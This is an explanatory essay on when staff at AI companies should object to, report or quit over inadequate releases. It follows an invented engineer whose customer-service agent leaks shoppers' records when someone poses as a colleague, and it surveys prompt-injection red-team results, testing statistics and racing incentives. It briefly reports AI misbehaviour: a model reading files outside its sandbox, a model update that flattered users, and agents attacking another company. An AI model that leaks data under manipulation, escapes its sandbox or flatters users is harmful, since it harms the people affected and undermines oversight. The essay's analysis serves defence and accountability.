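# Speaking up or quitting when an AI company releases inadequate products

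## What the employee faces and can do

Staff at AI companies sometimes conclude that their employer is about to release a product that does not work well enough or that will hurt people. They can object inside the company, report the matter outside it, resign, or say nothing. The product may be a shop's chatbot or the newest model from a frontier AI company, meaning a firm that develops the most capable general AI. Employees have the same choices in either case, but the stakes can be much higher at frontier companies. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter signed in 2024 by current and former employees of such companies, lists dangers including misinformation and a loss of control over autonomous systems that could end in human extinction.

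Conflicts of this sort seem fairly common in software generally. Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, surveyed 217 people who work on software. Of the 181 who answered the relevant question, 38% said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. The respondents came from a paid online panel and worked on all kinds of software, so the figure is only a rough guide to AI companies.

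In an invented example, Ruth is an engineer at a company that builds a customer-service agent for retailers. The agent is a language model that can look up purchases, change delivery addresses and issue refunds through a shop's order system. Two weeks before release, Ruth writes to the agent posing as a colleague in the support department who is sorting out a duplicate account, and it gives her a customer's name, address and recent orders. She tries the trick thirty times with small changes of wording, and it works four times.

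This happens because the agent can query every customer's record, and only a written instruction keeps it from sharing them. That instruction reaches the model in the same stream of text as the customer's messages, so a persuasive message can override it. The dependable fix is to make the order system return only the logged-in customer's records, whatever the agent requests. But another team runs that system, and Ruth guesses the change would take a month.

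### Unreliable, harmful or falsely described

Ruth has found that the agent lacks robustness, the ability to keep working as intended under unusual inputs, changed conditions or deliberate attack. Reliability is narrower. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI risk, defines it as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The agent could be reliable in normal use, serving ten thousand honest shoppers without a mistake, and still give an address to someone who lies to it.

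An attack differs from an accident because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a 13% chance of success (four in thirty), someone who makes ten attempts has a 76% chance of getting at least one stranger's record (1 − (26/30)^10). In the European Commission's text of the EU's AI Act, one paragraph of *Article 15* requires resilience to errors and faults, and another to outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses. Those duties cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which would not ordinarily include a shop's customer-service agent.

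An employee may object to a release for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, complained that debates about AI tend to assume that the products work and go straight to their ethics. From a public database, they selected 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology caused the reported harm. The causes they identified include impossible tasks, bad engineering, breakdowns after release and false claims by the maker.

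An unreliable product needs repair or more time. Raji and colleagues give the example of a Nest Labs smoke and carbon monoxide detector that users could silence by waving at it. The company found in testing that people could also turn it off by accident. No detector can recognize a wave perfectly, so this one needed a failsafe, which it lacked, and a recall followed in 2014. Disputes about reliability depend on evidence, and the two sides can often agree in advance on a test that would settle them.

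Testing does not help when the product works as designed and the design is the problem. Jack Poulson's case at Google in 2018 concerned AI tools for authoritarian surveillance, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin organisation that supports insiders at AI companies. Making such a tool more robust makes it do harm more reliably. An employee with this objection is disputing what the company should sell, and her managers may know all the facts she knows and still disagree.

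Sometimes the fault lies in what the company tells buyers. The American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's facial recognition service on members of Congress at its default setting, and the service falsely matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%. But Raji and colleagues point out that Amazon had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85% and had left the advice to raise them in manuals that users did not read. A company can fix this kind of fault by correcting the claim, without changing the code. It also has a legal reason to do so, because the US Federal Trade Commission can act against a misleading claim without proving intent to deceive.

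Ruth's first complaint is that the product is unreliable. If the sales team assures retailers that the agent reveals only a shopper's own orders, she can also complain that the product is falsely described. A retailer that knew the truth might refuse to connect its records. The difference also affects how firmly she should object. Raji and colleagues argue that a product that works calls for weighing costs and benefits, while one that does not work has no place on the market. That distinction is too simple for Ruth's agent, which helps nearly everyone who uses it but badly harms a few, so someone still has to weigh the benefits against the harm.

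### What she knows and what she may not see

Ruth has the transcripts and understands why the trick works. Nobody outside the company can try the agent until its release in two weeks, so only someone like her can warn about the leak before then. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says more generally that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about the limits of their systems, the adequacy of their safeguards and the level of risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index in which 14 large developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models in use. Outsiders can probe a product once it is on sale, but the California report notes that companies' terms of service often forbid safety research.

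But she sees only part of the situation. The order-system team may already have scheduled the login restriction. The first release may go to a few dozen staff using made-up records. A security group may have found the same leak in the spring and have a filter ready, or the company's lawyers may have given managers advice that she will never see. In Olson and colleagues' survey, only about a third of respondents said it was always clear how their code would affect the people who used it. The management scholars Near and Miceli note in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985) that what looks illegitimate to an employee may look correct to those in charge, because they have more information or apply different rules.

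The information Ruth lacks could make the company look worse as easily as better. Perhaps another engineer reported the leak a month ago and a manager closed the ticket. Ruth can't tell from her desk, but asking the order-system team would take her an hour. A manager who says safeguards exist can usually show them to her, or at least name the person responsible for them, so she should give much less weight to an assurance that comes with neither.

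### Exit, voice and the options between them

The usual terms for an employee's choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which examines what people do when a firm, organisation or state they belong to or depend on gets worse. For an employee, exit means leaving the company, with or without giving the reason in public. Voice means trying to change a decision by objecting to it, inside or outside the company. Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is the attachment that makes a person slower to leave and more willing to object. Managers sometimes use the word to mean keeping quiet, which is nearly the opposite. Hirschman also argued that easy exit can weaken voice.

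| Option | What Ruth would do | Exit or voice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fix it herself | Rewrite the agent's instructions and block the wordings that worked | Neither |
| Object to a manager | Show the transcripts and ask for a delay | Voice |
| Use a formal channel | File a report with the security or compliance office, or an ethics hotline | Voice |
| Refuse the task | Decline to approve the release or to work on it, and keep her job if she can | Voice |
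| Report outside | Tell a regulator, a retailer or a journalist | Voice |
| Resign quietly | Leave and give a personal reason | Exit |
| Resign in public | Leave and state what she found | Both |
| Stay silent | Carry on with other work | Neither |

She can take several of these steps in turn. Fixing the fault herself looks the most harmless, and for many faults it is simply her job. But here, new instructions might only cut the leak from four attempts in thirty to one. The weakness would remain, and it would be harder to persuade anyone that the order system needs changing. If she patches the agent, she should also tell the people responsible for the order system.

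Most of the named insiders whose cases AIWI has published first went to managers, leadership or a formal channel, and went outside the company when that failed. Shane Jones reported, first internally and then to regulators and the public, that Microsoft's image generator produced violent and harmful pictures. The product changed, and AIWI listed him as still at Microsoft in March 2026. These cases can't be used to estimate how often raising a concern internally works, because there are only six and AIWI chose them from known whistleblowers. An engineer whose manager listened and delayed the release would not appear among them.

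Silence is common too. Olson and colleagues asked further questions of people who had reported ethical problems in their employer's software. About 19% rarely or never gave their view to more senior colleagues, and a quarter could rarely or never intervene. Employees may stay silent more because they expect to achieve nothing than because they fear reprisals. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees who were asked which two considerations mattered most in deciding whether to report wrongdoing. About 80% chose the chance of achieving something, and about 40% chose protection from reprisals. Government staff in 1981 differ from AI engineers today, but *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, drew on interviews suggesting that many insiders at frontier companies do not know, understand or trust their internal reporting channels.

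### When an objection becomes whistleblowing

Whistleblowing occurs when an insider discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. It is external when that person is outside the company. In Near and Miceli's standard academic definition, current or former members of an organisation disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to people or organisations that may be able to act. This definition makes whistleblowing a form of voice. It excludes members who only suggest improvements to something the organisation has every right to do, as well as people with the authority to stop the practice themselves.

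Scholars disagree about whether internal complaints count as whistleblowing. Some limit the term to disclosures to outsiders. Others include any complaint that goes past the immediate supervisor, arguing that it already challenges the chain of command. Near and Miceli saw no evidence to justify excluding even a report to one's own boss, and their definition allows for both internal and external reports.

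On either view, Ruth's first message to her manager is closer to an ordinary bug report, because nobody has yet made an improper decision. Suppose the manager reads the transcripts and releases the agent anyway, while the sales team keeps telling retailers that the records are safe. If Ruth then writes to the compliance office or a regulator, she is reporting a practice that she has good reason to call illegitimate. Both messages describe the same leak, but by the second the company has knowingly accepted it and misled the retailers it will harm.

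### What she stands to lose

Retaliation is punishing someone for raising a concern, for example by dismissal, demotion or a bad reference. In Near and Miceli's model, an organisation that receives a complaint decides separately whether to stop the practice and whether to punish the person who reported it. Ruth's company could repair the leak but pass her over for promotion, or ignore the leak and leave her alone. Outcomes also varied for AIWI's six named insiders. AIWI reports that three founded organisations that now work on AI accountability, one stayed with the employer, and another won a legal vindication but cannot find work.

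Ruth may also have signed two kinds of agreement that restrict what she can say. A non-disclosure agreement forbids her to reveal confidential information, such as the transcripts. A non-disparagement agreement forbids her to criticise the company even with public information, so it could stop her from calling the agent careless after a newspaper had already described the leak. Companies can tie such agreements to vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights that an employee has already earned, so part of her pay may be at stake. According to The Information, OpenAI once required departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement to keep their vested equity, a policy that drew criticism in May 2024 and that the company has since removed.

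## Judging whether a product is unready for release

Before Ruth puts her job at risk, she should find out whether the leak makes the agent unfit for release or is the kind of fault that companies routinely ship and repair later. Most of the evidence will come from pre-release testing, meaning the checks a company runs on a product before customers can use it. She can work through it in this order:

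1. What should the product do, for whom, and with access to what?
2. What did the company test?
3. How long did the tests run, and how many trials did they include?
4. Who ran them?
5. Which failures did they find?
6. Which failures did managers accept, and why?
7. Did the company meet its own published standard?

The first answer affects how Ruth reads the others. Her agent is meant to tell shoppers about their own orders, so it never needs to give anyone a stranger's address. If the company had built the same agent for its support staff, who may look up any customer, her four "leaks" would be normal operation.

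### What the company tested

A good result in one setting may not carry over to another. In early 2026, according to VentureBeat, attackers tried 200 times to hijack Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment and failed every time. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one attempt had worked by the 200th was 78.6%. So Ruth should look for tests in which the agent is connected to the order system and someone lies to it.

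The choice of attacks matters too. VentureBeat pointed out that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 covered a single setting, using attacks the company already knew. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, called the previous model's score of 99.8% on that test "way too high to represent a realistic test". GPT-5.5 scored 96.3%, so the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, about eighteenfold.

Customers also receive the systems built around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on Claude Fable 5.1, includes some tests with a filter that passes suspicious requests to an older model. In one coding test, 9.26% of attacks succeeded, but the older model had handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response. No attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. An engineer who tested only the new model would have missed that the product was more vulnerable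 to attack.

### How many clean trials are enough

If a team runs n independent trials and the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians therefore treat 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate when no failures are seen.

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. At a million uses a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures daily. The true rate might be far lower, or even zero, but 300 trials cannot show that. To bound the rate at 1 in 100,000, the team needs about 300,000 trials without a failure.

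Small samples are weak evidence in Ruth's case too. If the trick works 13% of the time, she had about a 24% chance of seeing no leak in her first ten tries, and she might then have stopped testing. Her four successes in thirty are compatible with any true rate from about 4% to 31%, and even 4% is high for a trick that anyone can type. If she rewrites the agent's instructions and then gets thirty clean tries, she can rule out only rates above about 10%.

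A script could run 300,000 conversations, but the bound holds only if the trials resemble real use and do not all repeat the same few ideas. Testing many rewordings of Ruth's trick would reveal little about a different trick.

Some faults also take time to appear, or depend on conditions that short tests leave out. Anthropic acknowledged that its automated audit of the model's behaviour only thinly covered very long tasks and several agents working together. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, a fault that testing had not kept out of the release.

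### Attackers who try again

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries (1 − 0.99^100), assuming the tries are independent and each has the same chance of success.

Real attackers read a refusal, change the wording and try again, and they reuse or share what works. In one experiment, the security firm Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic reports that it succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts at the same scenarios. The low first figure therefore depended heavily on the attacker, although both versions had practised on the very scenarios used in the test, an advantage that most real attackers lack.

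Repeated tries can also achieve less than the formula predicts. Against the older Claude Opus 4.5, a strong attack worked 4.7% of the time in one try, 33.6% in ten and 63% in a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the tries had been independent, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. They were lower probably because the attack almost never works in some scenarios and works within a few tries in others. Ruth should therefore ask for measured results after 10 and 100 tries rather than calculate them from the single-try rate.

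The company can also limit how many tries an attacker gets. If it locks an account after three suspicious requests, the attacker has to keep opening new accounts, which takes time and makes detection more likely.

### Who ran the tests

In-house testers know the product best, but they may share the assumptions of the people who built it. Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 evaluations itself, but an outside partner noticed the model reading files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but acknowledged that outside evaluators had caught this and other recent incidents that its internal evaluations had missed.

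Some companies invite the public to attack their agents. Reflection, which develops the Beam model, is co-sponsoring a three-week contest with prizes for hijacking the versions of agents that customers use, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

No matter who runs the test, someone must decide what counts as a failure. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, an AI judge counted 19.6% of attack runs as successful, and a rule-based check counted 15.4%. If Ruth's company reports a leak rate, she should ask whether a reply that gives only a street name counts as a leak.

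### What imperfect but normal looks like

Ruth typed her trick directly into the chat. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker exploits the same weakness by hiding an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email or a product review.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts at such attacks on 13 leading models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 13 of 37 scenarios, at least one attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded.

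Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so these rates are higher than most real attackers would achieve. But successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

Newer models do better against known attacks. In September 2026, Anthropic published results from a fixed set of 1,804 attacks drawn from these competitions. Fable 5.1 gave way 0.1% of the time in one try and 1.0% in fifteen. The best rival model reached 9.2% in fifteen tries, and most fell between 24% and 53%. Harder tests of Fable 5.1 gave very different figures:

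| Setting | Added safeguards | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding, first attacker | No | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, first attacker | Yes | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | No | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Yes | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Web browser | No | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Web browser | Yes | 0% | 0 of 110 |

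The coding attackers had 200 attempts per scenario and the browser attackers had ten. No successful attacks in 110 scenarios is a good result, but by the 3/n rule it is consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.7% across similar scenarios. Anthropic judged this product fit to sell even though a determined attacker had broken 36 of 40 coding scenarios with the safeguards on. An employee who treats any successful attack as proof of negligence would have to object to every agent on the market.

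### A shared weakness and a skipped test

OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If Ruth tells her manager only that a clever message can fool the agent, he can fairly reply that every competitor's agent can be fooled too. Her finding reflects the current state of the technology, so it doesn't show that her company has been careless.

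If nobody tested whether the agent reveals other people's orders, the company does not know whether the leak rate is 0.1% or 30%. It cannot rely on a competitor's results, because the danger depends on which records its own agent can reach. The skipped test would also give Ruth reason to wonder what else the company left out. There may be an innocent explanation, such as that the first version had no access to real records and nobody updated the test plan. Either way, running the missing test is usually a much smaller request than delaying the release.

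A product can be unready for release even if its competitors share its weakness. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that companies should not rely on training models to resist attacks. They recommended designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from steering it. Competitors' models may have the same vulnerability, but her own company chose to give the agent unrestricted access to records, so that access is the stronger ground for her objection.

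### Accepted failures and the company's own standard

Every release goes out with known failures, so the sixth question is whether managers had a good reason for accepting them. A useful explanation covers what the failure is, how much harm it can do and what limits that harm. Anthropic manually checked the successful browser attacks in the table, found them all to be of low severity and said it was working on them. Ruth's leak would be harder to excuse on those grounds, because giving a stalker a single address could get someone killed.

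Some explanations for worrying test results are harder to assess. Anthropic also tested whether a version of the model with reduced safety training could run a deceptive political campaign on simulated social media. This version scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios, within the range Anthropic associates with its upper risk threshold for manipulation. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were near the test's ceiling and the targets were simulated users, not people. It also said that the fully trained model refused such tasks.

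Those reasons are sensible, since the threshold depends partly on whether real people come to trust the model. But Anthropic knew before the test that the targets were simulated. An employee could fairly ask what score would have counted as crossing the threshold, and whether anyone had written it down.

Published standards often leave this sort of question open. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risk against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest score was 34% and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and a company's practice may be better than its documents. But many of the commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them, using phrases such as "may consider"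 for major steps like pausing development.

An employee can check a commitment if it is specific. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI had promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Ruth's company probably has no policy on catastrophic risk, so the equivalent standards would be its security policy, its contracts with retailers and the promises on its website. If any of these includes a promise that shoppers can see only their own orders, the agent already breaks it.

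### How her own judgement can fail

Even with all the test results, Ruth may overestimate how often the agent would leak addresses, because she has watched thirty conversations with a liar and none with an honest shopper. If the agent handles 10,000 conversations a day and one of them is an attempt to get a stranger's address, a 13% success rate means about one leak a week. That is still serious, and it would get worse if the liar's wording spread, but it is a different problem from a leak in every eighth conversation.

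Ruth's profession can distort her view too. An engineer who looks for security holes all day will tend to rank them above other faults. A colleague in customer support might worry more about the agent refusing refunds to people who are owed them. Ruth should also compare the agent with the human support staff it replaces, since they sometimes give addresses to impostors too.

Other errors make people too lenient. Teams usually compare a new version with the previous one, so a bad result can look acceptable because the last was worse. VentureBeat reported that when the models ran in a browser without safeguards, attackers hijacked Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.7% of attempts and the later Opus 4.8 in 31.5%. That is progress, but nearly one attempt in three still worked. Comparing each version with the last can also hide small increases in danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed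 with Anthropic that its newest model had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological weapons. But he wanted to know what result would have crossed it, and he doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

Pay can have a similar effect. If Ruth's shares will be worth more after a successful launch, she has a motive to believe the manager who tells her that the leak is minor. She may not notice this motive, because each reason for going along can be reasonable on its own. Resentment can push her the other way if she has just missed a promotion. She can check her judgment by imagining that a rival had built the agent and that she had nothing to gain or lose. If she would call the rival's product unsafe based on the same transcripts, she should say the same of her own company's.

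### Deciding in advance what would settle it

The best protection is to write down the release criterion before seeing the results. For the leak, Ruth could write, "The order system refuses any request for a record that does not belong to the logged-in customer." This criterion needs no percentage because the order system is ordinary software that applies a fixed rule. An engineer can read the rule and check it with a few dozen requests, whereas testing whether the agent itself withholds other customers' records might take 300,000 conversations.

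Faults that depend on the model's behaviour need a numerical threshold. Ruth might ask for no wrongful refunds in 3,000 varied test conversations, which would put an upper limit of about 0.1% on the rate. She should also write down beforehand what the team will do if the test finds one. Otherwise the team may decide afterwards that the failure was untypical, or keep rerunning the test until it passes.

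Next she can ask a colleague to argue the other side, preferably someone who wants the release to go ahead and knows things she doesn't. Anthropic tried a version of this before releasing Claude Opus 5, when it gave another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, access to many internal discussions and asked it to look for omissions and misrepresentations in the draft safety assessment. Mythos 5 found the draft honest overall, but pointed out that it left out how Opus 5 behaves when directing other agents and understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic revised the text. The review was hardly independent, since the company's own model did it, but it compared the draft with evidence that the draft's readers could not see.

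Finally, Ruth should state what would change her mind. Proof that the login restriction works might lead her to drop the objection, and a closed ticket about the same leak might lead her to press harder. If she can think of nothing that would make her accept the release, she probably objects to the product itself.

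## Why competition rewards releasing before testing is done

Even if Ruth's evidence is sound and her managers accept it, they may release the agent on schedule, because a month spent changing the order system has a definite cost, while the leak may never cost the company anything. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that competition can push AI companies to spend less on safety than they would like. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time.

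### Who gains from an early release and who pays

Testing takes staff and time, and a safer product sometimes does less. The first company to sell a new kind of system can gain a lasting advantage. If Ruth's company signs up a chain of shops in November, a rival that releases a safer agent in January must persuade the chain to connect its records and train its staff again. Early sales also help a company attract investors. Askell and colleagues note that the first company can also secure hardware, data and talent before they become scarce.

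Being first isn't always an advantage. Later companies can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and see what regulators do, and some economists think these benefits usually outweigh those of being first. Askell and colleagues therefore offered their analysis as a pessimistic scenario in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. When a manager says the launch can't wait, Ruth can ask which customers the company expects to lose by waiting.

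A retailer watching a demonstration sees that the agent answers quickly and finds the right orders, but doesn't see the leak. An untested product would sell badly if buyers could recognise it, but if a tested agent and an untested one look the same, they will sell for about the same price, and the extra month of testing earns nothing. Buyers can wait to see which products fail, but by then someone has been hurt. The seller may not know its product is unsafe either, so an overconfident company can underspend on safety without meaning to.

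Much of the harm also falls on people outside the sale, which economists call a negative externality. The shopper whose address leaks did not choose the agent and pays its maker nothing. The retailer might be embarrassed and the maker might lose a contract, but the shopper might have to move house to escape a stalker. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that assesses the risk posed by people awaiting trial. If it is biased, the accused suffer more than the courts that bought it. Even in a very large disaster, a company can lose no more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

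### Two companies deciding whether to test

Each company must also guess what its rivals will do. In this example, Ruth's company and one competitor are building similar agents, and each can either finish testing or skip it and release early. The table gives the profit of Ruth's company, in millions of dollars, with the rival's in brackets.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth's company tests | 45 (45) | 25 (60) |
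| Ruth's company skips | 60 (25) | 40 (40) |

If the rival tests, Ruth's company makes 60 by skipping testing and 45 by testing. If the rival skips, Ruth's company makes 40 by skipping and 25 by testing. Skipping is better by 15 either way, so it doesn't matter how much the company trusts its rival. The rival faces the same choice and also skips. Each ends up with 40, although each would have made 45 if both had tested.

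Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem. It can arise even if managers at both companies sincerely prefer that everyone test.

### What would make testing pay

The profits from skipping testing already account for an expected accident cost of 10, such as a 10% chance of an accident that costs the company 100. This assumes that tested products have no accidents. Without that cost, a company that skipped alone would make 70, and two that both skipped would make 50 each.

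Let c be the expected accident cost of skipping testing. If its rival tests, a company earns 70 − c by skipping testing and 45 by testing. If the rival skips testing, these figures fall to 50 − c and 25. In both cases, testing is better when c exceeds 25.

Liability can raise c, the company's expected cost from an accident. Suppose the accident does 400 of damage, and the company pays 100 while shoppers bear the rest. If courts made the company pay for all of it, its expected cost would rise from 10 to 40, and both companies would test. But if the company went bankrupt after paying 200, its expected cost would be only 20, and it would still skip testing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants new AI laws to leave existing liability intact but says that liability alone cannot ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

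Audits instead let buyers see which product is safer. Suppose published audits reduce the profit from being the only company to skip testing from 60 to 40, because some retailers move to the tested agent. Ruth's company would now rather test if its rival tests (45 against 40), but still rather skip if its rival skips (40 against 25). If the company thinks its rival will test with probability p, testing brings in 45p + 25(1 − p) on average and skipping brings in 40. Testing is more profitable only when p is above 75%. So even with audits, a company may skip testing because it believes, perhaps wrongly, that its rivals will skip it too.

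A shared rule can make skipping tests unprofitable whatever the rival does. The expected penalty has to exceed 15, so if inspectors catch half of the companies that skip, the fine must be more than 30. If the two companies only promise each other to test, with no penalty, each still gains 15 by breaking the promise in a single release. Over many releases, a company that cheats once may lose 5 each time afterwards, because its rival stops testing too. After more than three of those releases, its losses exceed the 15 it gained. But this deters cheating only if the rival can find out about it.

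Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulation, liability and buyers' reactions have made selling unsafe drugs expensive.

### Racing for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme contest, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

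A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. These effects balance when s = μ/(en). The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

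When μ = 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest. If enmity (e) is also 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk with two teams disappears.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the risk. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk rises from one half to two thirds once each team knows its own capability. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team's safety depends on its lead over the second team, so it takes few precautions when that lead is narrow. Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because then a weak team that cuts corners is less likely to win.

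The model has one race, one winner and no customers, courts or regulators, so it describes Ruth's market poorly and its percentages aren't forecasts. It does show that a race can be dangerous even when a disaster would hurt every team, and that close competition increases the danger.

### Google's launch of Bard

Google had built chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had mostly kept them from the public. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. In Google's promotional material, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the error became widely known. Six weeks later, Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain through a waiting list.

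Bloomberg reported that April that employees who tried Bard had called it a "pathological liar", and that one had begged colleagues not to launch it. It also reported that Google's head of AI governance had overruled a risk assessment in which her team found Bard was not ready. She replied that senior leaders had approved a limited, experimental launch with added safeguards.

The timing suggests that a rival's release changed what Google was willing to ship. Google's shares may have fallen because investors thought the product was careless, or because they feared Google was falling behind, which would give it a reason to hurry. Either way, investors were reacting to a mistake in an advertisement, while the faults employees had found were still private.

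### Commercial pressure in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei (2026) similarly wrote that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can worsen AI's risks. He asked every frontier company to give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so. When Anthropic later delayed training a model by six weeks, he called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

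Many employees have raised the issue too. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that more than 1,100 staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI development if necessary. Others have acted alone, such as Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September.

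According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing stock-market listings at valuations of around a trillion dollars. A listing can add to the pressure to release early, because investors can see revenue and release dates but can't easily see how well a company tests, so a delay may look like weakness. But companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must disclose important risks, and investors can sue if they were misled.

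In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agreed with Amodei about the race but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it. Karpf added in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing. Willingness to delay a listing is a fair test of a company's priorities but not a conclusive one, since a company that gave up the money might fall behind less careful rivals. Ruth's manager could make the same argument about her agent, but so could every company in the race, including the least careful.

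### The case for releasing early

Some faults appear only in real use. Customers make typos, change their minds halfway through and ask for things that no tester imagined. If the agent issues a wrongful refund in one conversation in 5,000, a test of 300 conversations has about a 6% chance of catching it, while a pilot with 20,000 conversations has about a 98% chance. Ruth's company might never find this fault if it refused to release anything until it had found every fault.

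So early release can be part of testing, and a limited release is often better than another month of internal testing. But someone has to read the logs, and the company must be able to withdraw the product quickly. Any harm should also be small and reversible. A shop can correct a wrongful refund, but it cannot take back a customer's address once a stalker has it. Ruth's company could run its pilot with invented records, or leave out order lookups until the login restriction works. If it calls a full launch a "beta" and connects every customer's data, it is testing the product on shoppers who haven't agreed to that.

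A bad product can also damage a company's reputation. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies have good reason to be careful when they expect to deal with the same customers and regulators for years. A shop that suffers a leak can warn others. This pressure is strongest for faults that customers notice and can trace to the product, but a shopper may never learn how a stranger got her address.

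Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also raise standards, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He also said that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

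Mowshowitz likes the recruiting effect but worries that applicants may praise a practice mainly to show they would fit in. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to build more powerful AI at the same time, which encourages rivals to speed up. If the best company's standard is too low, matching it won't make the others safe.

### How far the pauses went

In summer and autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work, which the simplest version of the two-company example would not predict. After its agents attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. It also kept its largest planned run on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued.

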